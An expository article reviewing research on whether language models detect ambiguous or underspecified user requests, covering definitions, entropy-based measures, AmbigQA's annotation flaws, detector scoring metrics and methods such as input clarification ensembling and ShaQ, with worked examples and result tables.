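# Whether language models can tell when a user's request is ambiguous

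## What makes a request ambiguous

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes responses to what people type. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People talk to them in ordinary language, which often leaves open what the speaker wants. An assistant can respond to such a request by guessing the most likely meaning and acting on it, writing a longer answer that covers several meanings, or asking a clarifying question to find out what the user meant. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) sort the published methods in roughly this way in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*. To choose sensibly among these options, an assistant must first notice that the request is unclear, and much recent research tries to measure whether models do.

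### Kinds of unclear request

A *reading* is an interpretation of a request that is specific enough to determine what would fulfill it. For "Set an alarm for seven", "an alarm at 7 a.m. tomorrow" is a reading. "An alarm tomorrow" is too vague to be one, because it doesn't specify whether an alarm at 7 p.m. would fulfill the request.

An *ambiguous request* has at least two plausible readings that call for incompatible responses. A stock example is "What is the capital of Georgia?", since the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses incompatibility between answers as its only test of ambiguity. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) defines the term in nearly the same way and gives the example of a database search for "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget".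 The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the two readings return different lists of films. Checking for words with two senses would miss this ambiguity, because every word in the request has a plain meaning.

An *underspecified request* leaves out a detail needed to fulfil it as the user wants, even if its wording is clear. For example, "Book me a flight to Rome" doesn't include a date. Linguists distinguish underspecification from ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker who plans to visit "one of my sisters". The phrase has one clear meaning, even though the listener doesn't learn which sister. The distinction matters less for an assistant. If a dozen travel dates are plausible, the flight request has a dozen plausible readings, each requiring a different ticket, so it is both underspecified and ambiguous.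 If the user's calendar has only one free weekend, the request still lacks a date but has only one plausible reading.

A *vague request* contains a term with no sharp boundary, as in "Turn the music down a bit". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science characterises vague words by their borderline cases (is a man of 180 cm tall?) and treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the candidate meanings are close together. "Tall" could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", for example, whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats vagueness as a separate phenomenon. Under either classification, because the candidate meanings are close, an assistant that turns the volume down slightly too far has nearly done what the user wanted, unlike one that misreads "Georgia" and names Atlanta to someone planning a trip to the Caucasus.

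An *open-ended request* has one reading and many good responses. Lee and colleagues give the example "How should I organize my desk?" Ten people could give ten different answers without any of them misunderstanding the question.

Research papers use different terms and categories for ambiguity. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) use "underspecified" as an umbrella term for questions with a missing component ("what's the capital?"), an unclear reference ("the Giants", who may play football or baseball), an open perspective (whether the outbreak of the First World War is meant in the political or the military sense) or an unsettled standard ("the best smartwatches"). Tanjim and colleagues found that two earlier papers had assigned the same question, about the real name of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film, to quite different types of ambiguity.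 Papers that report results on "ambiguous questions" may therefore have tested rather different things.

Whether a request is ambiguous also depends on how much context comes with it. Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I ordered filet mignon", does not specify whether the meat should come cooked or raw. Diners at a restaurant expect it cooked, while customers at a butcher's expect it raw. The request "A filet mignon, please" therefore has two possible readings on its own but only one in either place. An assistant in daily use may have earlier messages, a calendar or a location to go on, while a model in a benchmark test often gets only the question. Context can also create an ambiguity that the words alone do not show.

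### Two Sams and two reports

"Send the report to Sam" looks perfectly clear until the address book turns out to hold two Sams. Suppose one is a colleague and the other a client, and that, going by the user's habits, the colleague is the intended Sam with probability 0.7 and the client with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the report exists in a final version (probability 0.9) and a draft (0.1), and that which Sam the user means has no bearing on which version the user means. The two choices are then independent, and multiplying their probabilities gives four readings:

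| Reading | Probability $p$ | $\log_2(1/p)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version to the colleague | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Final version to the client | 0.27 | 1.89 | 0.51 |
| Draft to the colleague | 0.07 | 3.84 | 0.27 |
| Draft to the client | 0.03 | 5.06 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to the *entropy* of the distribution, $H = \sum_i p_i \log_2(1/p_i)$, which here is about 1.35 bits. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one option is certain, one bit for a fair coin toss, and two bits for four equally likely options. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the *effective number of readings*, which is easier to picture than bits. Here it is $2^{1.35}$, or about 2.5, so the doubt about Sam and the report is as large as it would be with roughly two and a half equally likely readings.

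Entropy and the effective number of readings are more informative than a simple count, because requests with the same count can call for quite different behaviour. If four readings are equally likely, an assistant that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. With the probabilities in the table, the best guess is right 63% of the time. If one reading had probability 0.97 and the other three had 0.01 each, the count would still be four, but the entropy would fall to about 0.24 bits and the effective number to about 1.2, and most users would want the assistant to go ahead.

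The count also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for interpretations. If we add a third Sam, a contact from years ago whom the user means with probability 0.001 (subtracted from the client's probability), the count rises from four to six, but the entropy rises by only about a hundredth of a bit.

In this example, entropy also shows how much each choice contributes to the doubt. The two choices are independent, so their entropies add, with about 0.88 bits coming from which Sam is meant and 0.47 from which version. Most of the doubt is about the recipient, which a list of four readings would not have shown. But entropy doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. Sending a draft to a client may be much worse than sending the final report to the wrong colleague, and both errors count the same in the calculation.

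### AmbigQA

To test whether a model notices ambiguity, researchers need requests whose possible readings somebody has already worked out. Most use AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset built from 14,042 questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real questions that people typed into Google. (Some papers call the data AmbigNQ and keep "AmbigQA" for the task.) Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. Where they found several, they rewrote the question once per answer, so that each rewrite asked for one thing. For example, they split "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" into a question about the recording (Merry Clayton) and another about the tour (Lisa Fischer). Each rewrite, paired with its answer, represents one reading of the original question.

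*ASQA* (2022), a later dataset that builds on these questions, reports that at least one annotator marked 7,207 of them, or 51%, as ambiguous. Each ambiguous question has between 2 and 46 readings. The share of ambiguous questions varies with the subset of data. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, drew 1,000 questions at random, of which 575 were ambiguous, with about 4.3 readings each. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, used the development set, which researchers use for tests because the official test set is not public. They removed 170 questions with conflicting annotations. Of the remaining 1,832, 58.5% were ambiguous, with three readings on average.

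Those conflicts reflect a wider problem with how datasets label ambiguity. Huang and colleagues left AmbigQA out of their main dataset because its crowdworkers had applied inconsistent thresholds for what counts as unclear, and used only hand-checked examples from it in a smaller test set. Lee and colleagues found 206 questions that earlier work had labeled ambiguous even though their answers do not conflict. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine stands, and its answers name a peak, a state and a country, which all describe the same place.

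Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list of AmbigQA's faults in *What Is a Clarification?*. They went through its questions by hand to build AmbigQA-HQ, a repaired set of 100. Some questions were never ambiguous. "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" is a single question in two parts, but the annotators had split it into a "when" reading and a "where" reading. Other questions were ambiguous but had readings missing, or had a rewrite that still allowed several answers. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", six rewrites had only two distinct answers, Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, and Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it, so counting rewrites would overstate the number of readings. A few answers were wrong. For example, AmbigQA dates the filming of the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* to July 1974, a year too late.

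Answers also go out of date. The rewrites of "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" specify 2017, 2016 and June 2014. Tang and colleagues rejected the question because "latest" has only one answer at any given time. A model that gives the current version in 2026 would match none of the stored answers, and a careless evaluation would mark it wrong.

Even with corrected labels, the dataset would not show what the people who typed these questions meant, because nobody asked them. The annotators reconstructed the possible readings afterwards using Wikipedia, and may well have found some that the searcher would never have considered. The dataset also doesn't record how likely each reading is. For the earlier example, it would list the four readings without probabilities such as 0.63 and 0.03. Baan and colleagues follow common practice in treating every rewrite as something a user might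 have intended, and for part of their scoring they pick one at random. In the example, an even draw would pick sending the draft to the client as often as sending the final version to the colleague. This can make clarifying questions look more useful than they would be to real users, most of whom may have wanted the obvious reading.

Baan and colleagues use the dataset despite knowing its problems, because it is the standard in the field, which makes results comparable, and because many popular alternatives derive from AmbigQA or Natural Questions. Those alternatives inherit the same problems, and Baan and colleagues think they add little independent evidence. Similar results across several benchmarks may therefore be weaker evidence about a model than they seem.

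### Scoring a detector

A *detector* is any procedure that labels requests as ambiguous or unambiguous, whether it asks a model directly or computes something from the model's outputs. Its accuracy is the share of its labels that are right. On Su and Cardie's sample of 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions, a detector that always answers "ambiguous" has an accuracy of 57.5%.

*Accuracy per class* exposes the trick by reporting the two kinds of question separately: 100% on the ambiguous ones, 0% on the others. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, here 50%, which is also what coin tosses would earn. (Where a system chooses among three actions, such as answering, asking and declining, always picking the same one earns a third.)

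*F1* combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous requests that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. For the detector that always answers "ambiguous", precision is 57.5% and recall is 100%, so F1 comes to 73%. That is a respectable-looking number for a procedure that does nothing. Compare it with a detector that gets 70% of each class right:

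| Detector | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1, ambiguous class | F1, unambiguous class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 57.5% | 50% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Right on 70% of each class | 70% | 70% | 72.9% | 66.5% |

The useless detector, which labels every request ambiguous, scores higher than the other detector on F1 for the ambiguous class. Reporting F1 for both classes, as Lee and colleagues do, or averaging the two into a *macro F1* corrects for this. Here the useless detector's macro F1 is 36.5%, against 69.7% for the other. Models can also be biased toward labeling requests unambiguous. In Su and Cardie's tests, GPT-4, by now an old model, correctly classified around 90% of the unambiguous questions but only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones, a balanced accuracy of about 52% to 59%.

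F1 can also grade a list of answers against a reference list, and the score then depends on the quality of the labels. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 once per question to list all plausible answers, and compared its lists with the reference answers it could give when the question was spelled out. The average F1 was 68% on their repaired questions and 47% on the original AmbigQA. They attribute the general gap between the two sets mostly to annotation errors, which is plausible, though the sets also contain different questions.

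Many detectors give each request a score but don't set a threshold for calling it ambiguous. Researchers evaluate these detectors with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unambiguous one, with ties counting half. Suppose three ambiguous requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unambiguous ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a detector that gives every request the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, a detector with a high AUROC can still ask users too many clarifying questions if its designers set the threshold too low.

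None of these scores carries over directly to everyday use, where the share of ambiguous requests may be very different from AmbigQA's. That share varies widely even among benchmarks. Huang and colleagues ran a classifier based on the small model Qwen3-4B on four question sets. It flagged between 16% of questions (in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions) and 53% (in FRAMES) as underspecified. The classifier was right on only 77% of the questions that an expert had checked, so false alarms alone might account for much of the lower figure. The share of ambiguous requests strongly affects precision, the fraction of flags that are correct. If one request in ten were ambiguous, the detector in the table that is right on 70% of each class would still have a balanced accuracy of 70%, but only about one in five of its flags would be correct.

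## Doubt about what the user means and doubt about the facts

Many ambiguity detectors begin by measuring how much a model's answers vary. If a model gives two different answers when asked the same question ten times, it is evidently uncertain. It may be uncertain about which reading the user has in mind (*intent uncertainty*) or about the right answer once the reading is fixed (*factual uncertainty*).

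Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call the first "denotational" and the second "epistemic". They write the probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ as a sum over the readings $d$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(d \mid q)\, P(a \mid d)$$

The first factor represents uncertainty about what the user means, and the second represents uncertainty about the facts. Only the sum is visible in the answers, and very different factors can produce the same sum.

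### One bit of entropy, two remedies

Suppose a model asked "What is the capital of Georgia?" gives equal weight to the country and the US state and knows both capitals. Half of its answers will be Tbilisi and half Atlanta. The question "What was the capital of the US state of Georgia in 1800?" has one reading and one right answer, Louisville. A model that has learned the names of the state's early capitals but not their dates might answer Louisville half the time and Augusta the other half. In both cases the entropy of the answers is one bit.

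The two cases need opposite remedies. A clarifying question settles the first at once, and knowing more about Georgia would not help. The assistant can settle the second by consulting an encyclopedia. Asking the user would waste time, since people who ask for the capital in 1800 presumably don't know it. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever the entropy passed some threshold would bother the second user needlessly.

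Entropy can also miss uncertainty about what the user means. If a model always takes "Georgia" to mean the state, it will answer "Atlanta" every time it is asked for the capital, so the entropy of its answers will be zero even if many users meant the country.

### "Aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Research on uncertainty has an older pair of terms for a similar distinction. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that remains however much a model learns. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance, so more or better training would reduce it. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) count ambiguity as aleatoric. Their example is "Who is the president of this country?", where no amount of political knowledge tells the model which country the user means. Uncertainty about the facts is then epistemic. This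 mapping is natural enough, but it is imperfect in two ways.

A chatbot can reduce its uncertainty about what a user means by asking a question such as "Which country?", which conflicts with the idea that aleatoric uncertainty can't be reduced. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that this uncertainty is aleatoric if we consider only the conversation so far, but epistemic if we consider what the chatbot could find out in its next turn. They borrow an argument from engineering, where Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded that the label depends only on which uncertainties somebody intends to reduce. On that view, uncertainty about what the user means is epistemic until the assistant stops asking questions, then becomes aleatoric.

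The other problem with the term "aleatoric" is that it also covers questions with one reading and several right answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) study only this kind of question in *The Illusion of Certainty*, and give the example of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. They exclude unclear questions, which a clarification can resolve, but those are the ones Hou and colleagues call aleatoric. Both groups write about "ambiguity". Cole and colleagues say they don't address aleatoric uncertainty, yet intent uncertainty is one of their two main subjects. "Intent" and "factual" are safer terms here.

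### Clarifying first, then measuring

If the answers alone can't separate the two doubts, one option is to change the question and see what happens to the answers. Hou and colleagues, who first posted their method in 2023, call it *input clarification ensembling*. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the request, such as "Georgia means the country" and "Georgia means the US state".
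2. A model (the same or another) answers the request with each clarification attached. Hou and colleagues sample ten answers each time.
3. A model groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Atlanta" and "It's Atlanta" count as one. The share of answers in each group gives a probability distribution for each clarification.
4. The distributions are averaged into one, and its entropy is split into two parts.

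With $X$ for the request, $C$ for the clarification and $Y$ for the answer, the split is

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{disagreement between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid X, C)\big]}_{\text{average doubt within each}}$$

The last term is the entropy that remains, on average, after a clarification. Subtracting it from the total leaves the middle term, the *mutual information*, which is how many bits we would expect to learn about the model's answer from hearing the clarification. Here is the calculation for the two Georgia questions and for a third that combines them:

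| Question | Answers after clarification | Total | Disagreement | Doubt within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Georgia | Country: Tbilisi. State: Atlanta | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Capital of the US state of Georgia in 1800 | Louisville or Augusta, half each | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Capital of Georgia in 1800 | Country: Tbilisi. State: Louisville or Augusta, half each | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

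The second question has nothing to clarify, so every version gets the same even split of answers, with no disagreement between versions. For the third, an assistant would do well to ask which Georgia the user means, then look up the answer if it's the state. The method also helps with the model that always answers Atlanta. Once a clarification mentions the country, Tbilisi appears among the answers, and total uncertainty rises from zero to one bit.

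Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the last term estimates epistemic, or factual, uncertainty only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. The request "Name an animal that lives in the desert" breaks this assumption. A model that can name dozens of desert animals will give varied answers under any clarification, so the term will be high even though the model has the relevant knowledge. The term can also be too low. If a model always gives the same false answer under a given reading, its answers have no entropy within that reading, and the term doesn't register the error.

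The first term depends on the quality of the clarifications. In the original tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 200 AmbigQA questions with clarifications by GPT-4, and the disagreement term detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72. Plain answer entropy and asking the model directly each scored 0.55. When Hou and colleagues used AmbigQA's human-written rewrites instead, the disagreement term's AUROC rose to 0.90. The rewrites come from the same annotation as the labels, which inflates the 0.90, but the increase still suggests that finding a question's possible readings is harder than measuring the disagreement between them.

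The method did less well in a later test. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, used it as a baseline on AmbigQA and got an AUROC of 0.61 with GPT-4, and between 0.62 and 0.65 when GPT-5.4 mini and two Gemini models supplied the answers. The setups differ, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable with the original ones, but the newer models clearly didn't solve the problem.

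Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, object to the whole approach of having a model reword the question. To reword an ambiguous question, they argue, a model must first understand it, and in doing so it may settle on one reading and remove the ambiguity before anyone has measured it. The objection is strongest against paraphrases, which are supposed to leave the meaning open. Clarifications are supposed to settle it, so they cause trouble only when they all settle it the same way, as would happen if every clarification of "Georgia" were about the state. (A model might also invent an ambiguity that would excuse its own factual error, which would move factual doubt into the wrong column.)

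Chen and colleagues instead make small mechanical edits that require no understanding, such as swapping in a dictionary synonym or expanding "Who's" to "Who is", and measure how much the answers vary. These edits may avoid the objection, but they hardly solve the problem on AmbigQA. On AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, the two versions of the method had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.63 for Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for plain entropy and 0.50 to 0.55 for direct questioning. The edits did better on questions from conversations (0.58 to 0.65).

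### Why entropy predicts errors, and when it stops

Most uncertainty measures are designed to predict when a model's answer is likely to be wrong, not to detect ambiguity. Tomov and colleagues explain why entropy predicts errors well for questions with one right answer but fails for questions with several.

Their argument compares two distributions over answers. One, $p$, is the model's. The other, $p^*$, is the true distribution, which gives each right answer its proper share. The mismatch between them is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p)$. It is zero if the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the model gives too little probability to answers that deserve more. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as this mismatch and aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of $p^*$, and the two add up to a total:

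$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p)$$

If there is only one right answer, $y^*$, then $H(p^*)$ is zero and the mismatch is $\log_2 (1/p(y^*))$, which depends only on the probability the model gives to that answer.

High entropy now guarantees a large mismatch, because a model that spreads its probability widely gives little to any answer, including the right one. In the Louisville case, the right answer has a probability of 0.5, so the mismatch is one bit. It would also be one bit if Augusta had been right.

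Low entropy guarantees less. The model has put nearly all its probability on one answer, so the mismatch is tiny if that answer is right and huge if it is wrong. But a model that does well on average can't make many huge errors, so low entropy usually goes with a small mismatch. Together, these two results explain why entropy has worked so well on quiz questions.

Some questions have several right answers, such as "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?" If Elsa and Anna should each get half the probability, a model that splits its answers evenly between them has one bit of entropy and no mismatch. If only one name were right, the same split would have a mismatch of one bit. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that for any $p$ over $K$ possible answers, one $p^*$ gives a mismatch of zero and another gives a mismatch of at least $\log K$. Nobody can distinguish these cases from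 the model's answer distribution alone.

Averaging several models doesn't help. If one always answers "Elsa" and another always answers "Anna", their answers differ as much as possible, even though their average is exactly right.

The two one-bit Georgia questions are in the same position, since their answer distributions have the same shape. Input clarification ensembling gets around the theorem for them because it also uses how the answers change when the question changes. It can't do the same for the *Frozen* question, which has only one reading.

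To test the argument, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known $p^*$. They took questions from AmbigQA and from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several right answers, and searched English Wikipedia for passages in which keywords from the question occurred together with each answer. A second model checked that each passage stated the fact. They then treated each answer's share of the passages as its true probability. For the *Frozen* question, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting datasets are MAQA∗, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA∗, with 2,553. Counts from another large text collection gave similar distributions.

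They then tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without instruction tuning. Each score below is the probability that a measure correctly ranks two questions by the size of the model's mismatch, so 0.5 is chance. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. A *probe* is a small predictor trained on a model's internal activations.

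| Measure | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probes | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |

The fall is steep, though their term "near-random" fits MAQA∗ better than AmbigQA∗. On the questions whose true distributions were most spread out, many measures did worse than chance, so higher entropy went with a smaller mismatch.

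The weak point is treating Wikipedia counts as the truth. A model that answers "Elsa" every time never gives a wrong answer, yet it scores as mistaken because a third of the passages were about Anna. So some of the measured errors are ones no user would notice. But the theorem doesn't depend on the counts, and it matters more to anyone hoping to infer a user's intent from a single entropy score.

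### Uncertainty measures tested by source

A fairer comparison would keep the questions on the same subject and vary only the source of doubt. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three questions for this purpose. GPT-5 drafted the questions and human annotators checked them. Each set has a clear question with one answer, a clear question with several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and a question missing a crucial detail, such as one about a language spoken in "that region".

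The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. When given the incomplete questions, they overwhelmingly picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, like the model that always answers Atlanta. Entropy is therefore too high when a model can give many good answers, and too low when it has picked one interpretation without stating it.

Goloburda and colleagues then discarded the answers with the highest uncertainty scores and checked how much the rest improved. All the measures tracked answer quality best on the clear, single-answer questions. Measures that combine word probabilities with agreement between samples did best on those questions, but measures based on probabilities alone could do better when several answers were acceptable. When the test included incomplete questions, asking the model how confident it was in its answer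 did especially well, ranking first for Qwen and second for Gemma. In that test, a direct answer to an incomplete question counted as an error. Since the models nearly always answered directly, a measure could score well just by assigning more uncertainty to incomplete questions than to complete ones. The result therefore mostly reflects how well the measures detect ambiguity, and the ambiguity was obvious because annotators had removed details until nobody could answer without asking.

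A score named after one source of doubt may measure another. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) compute three scores by varying one thing at a time: the wording of the question ("input ambiguity"), the model's parameters ("knowledge gaps") and the random sampling of answers. They illustrate input ambiguity with a question about which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. Paraphrases of the question drew different answers, giving a score of 0.72. But the question has only one plausible reading, so the score more likely reflects a model that doesn't know the answer and guesses differently each time. The knowledge score was no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) at predicting errors on TriviaQA, a test of knowledge, for either Llama 3 8B or Gemma 3 27B. Taparia and colleagues warn that the three sources overlap and don't add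 up to a total.

Even an imperfect way of separating the two kinds of doubt might be useful. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether a question was ambiguous, and gave its estimate to a second system that predicted whether the model's answer was wrong. One version of the second system combines two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones, and uses the estimate to weight them. They scored it with a ratio that is 0 if discarding answers by predicted error works no better than discarding them at random, and 1 if it works perfectly. With semantic entropy as the only uncertainty measure, this version raised the ratio for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA from 0.42 to 0.51. With six measures combined, the ratio rose only from 0.56 to 0.57.

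One example compares "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" (256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops increasing) with a question about the number of lines in a sonnet. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the Pac-Man answer a 74% chance of being wrong, and a version that also used the ambiguity estimate lowered this to about zero. The estimated probabilities of ambiguity were close, at 0.53 for the Pac-Man question and 0.44 for the sonnet question.

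There are two reasons for caution. First, the estimates often helped more than the true labels did. In the semantic entropy test, the true labels raised the ratio only to 0.47. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. They may be right, but the estimate also uses the model's uncertainty scores, so some of the gain could come from information about errors that has nothing to do with ambiguity. Second, the scoring accepts an answer that fits any one reading of the question, so an answer can count as correct even if the user wanted the other number of levels in Pac-Man.

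A model can also report the two doubts separately. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompted shopping and household agents to state at each step how confident they were in their next action and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how incomplete the request was. An agent that rated the incompleteness at 0.5 or above had to ask for clarification. Matsnev had removed details from half of the tasks. The F1 for asking on those tasks, averaged over GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, was 0.68 for household tasks and 0.46 for shopping tasks. Prompts for a single confidence score did much worse.

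However, an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67. In the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 beat that, and GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests. The household results are better than F1 alone suggests, since the agents made the right decision on 62 to 76% of tasks, compared with 50% for always asking. Having two scales lets a model report doubt about the request, but only if it detects that the request is unclear.

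### Tracing the doubt to particular words

A single score for intent uncertainty doesn't show what to ask the user about. Lee, Yoon and Lee's method, *ShaQ*, divides the disagreement term from input clarification ensembling among the phrases that cause it. One model call identifies the ambiguous phrases, and another writes possible interpretations of each. A third answers the request under every combination of interpretations, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning.

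It is difficult to measure how much uncertainty each phrase contributes because phrases interact. Lee, Yoon and Lee give the example of a man in a suit who enters a "bank", and ask whether he wanted to make a deposit. The man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or the side of a river. If all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Clarifying either phrase first removes 0.31 bits, and clarifying the other then removes the remaining 0.50. If we credited each phrase with the amount it removes when clarified last, the total would be 1 bit, which is more than the original 0.81.

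ShaQ uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. It averages a phrase's contribution over every order in which one could clarify the phrases. For phrase $k$ out of $n$, with $A$ standing for any set of phrases clarified earlier,

$$\phi_k = \sum_{A \not\ni k} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\; I(Y; C_k \mid X, C_A)$$

Each phrase in the example gets $(0.31 + 0.50)/2$, or about 0.41 bits, and the two shares add up to the total of 0.81. In the request to send the report to Sam, where the two choices were independent, the shares would be 0.88 bits for the recipient and 0.47 for the version.

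The arithmetic is exact, but the inputs are still a model's guesses. ShaQ also generates the interpretations of each phrase independently, so it includes the combination in which the robber walks to the riverbank, which Lee, Yoon and Lee consider ruled out.

ShaQ's largest improvement in detecting ambiguity was on AmbiEnt, a collection of ambiguous sentences for testing whether one statement follows from another. With GPT-5.4 mini, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for input clarification ensembling. The two methods were close on AmbigQA, where ShaQ scored 0.66 against 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.64 against 0.65 when GPT-5.4 mini supplied the answers. This is probably because many AmbigQA questions contain no visibly ambiguous phrase and have a second reading only because of facts about the world, such as the existence of both a recording and a tour.

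Lee, Yoon and Lee also had a language model play a user who rewrites an unclear question after seeing the scores. The simulated user changed 5.5 words on average with ShaQ's phrase-by-phrase scores, and 6.8 with a single score from input clarification ensembling. The entropy of the answers fell by only 0.04 with ShaQ's scores, which left nearly all of the doubt in place, and rose by 0.06 with the single score.

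## Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous

Input clarification ensembling and ShaQ both take many model calls for every request. Asking the model once whether the request is ambiguous would take much less compute. The reply is a *verbalized estimate*, a judgement about ambiguity that the model states in words. It can be a yes or no, a list of readings, a count, or a probability for each reading, in increasing order of difficulty for the model.

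Early results were discouraging. The 2023 paper that introduced AmbiEnt was titled *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark of unclear queries, showed that models struggled to ask good clarifying questions even when they had detected an ambiguity. Models have since improved a great deal, and researchers have begun to compare how a model judges a request with how it behaves when it has to fulfil that request.

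### Yes or no

Su and Cardie ran the fullest comparison, published in May 2026, on their sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions. They tested six OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two Claude models and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all of them well behind the best models of late 2026. (It is unclear which Claude models they used. They write of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, but one of their tables gives the identifiers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.)

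The prompt defined ambiguity broadly, so that a question counted as ambiguous if, for example, it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts". The model had to give a verdict, explain it and list the interpretations if it found several. Each model judged every question twice, once on its own and once with Wikipedia passages retrieved for it. The table gives the percentages of ambiguous and unambiguous questions that the models labeled correctly, and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two.

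| Model | Alone: ambiguous | Alone: clear | Alone: balanced | Passages: ambiguous | Passages: clear | Passages: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 48 | 62 | 75 | 53 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61 | 59 | 60 | 45 | 80 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 38 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 51 | 56 | 48 | 71 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 94 | 55 | 27 | 91 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 | 40 | 52 | 81 | 21 | 51 |
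| Claude Sonnet | 55 | 70 | 62 | 64 | 70 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku | 69 | 38 | 54 | 63 | 61 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 32 | 51 | 56 | 61 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 37 | 52 | 69 | 43 | 56 |

None of these models was good at the task, since random guessing would score 50%. When given the questions alone, GPT-4o labeled 80% of the ambiguous ones as ambiguous, but it also gave that label to 62% of the clear ones. Most of the models also tended to call questions ambiguous. The broad definition in the prompt may have encouraged this, since almost any question could refer to different time periods.

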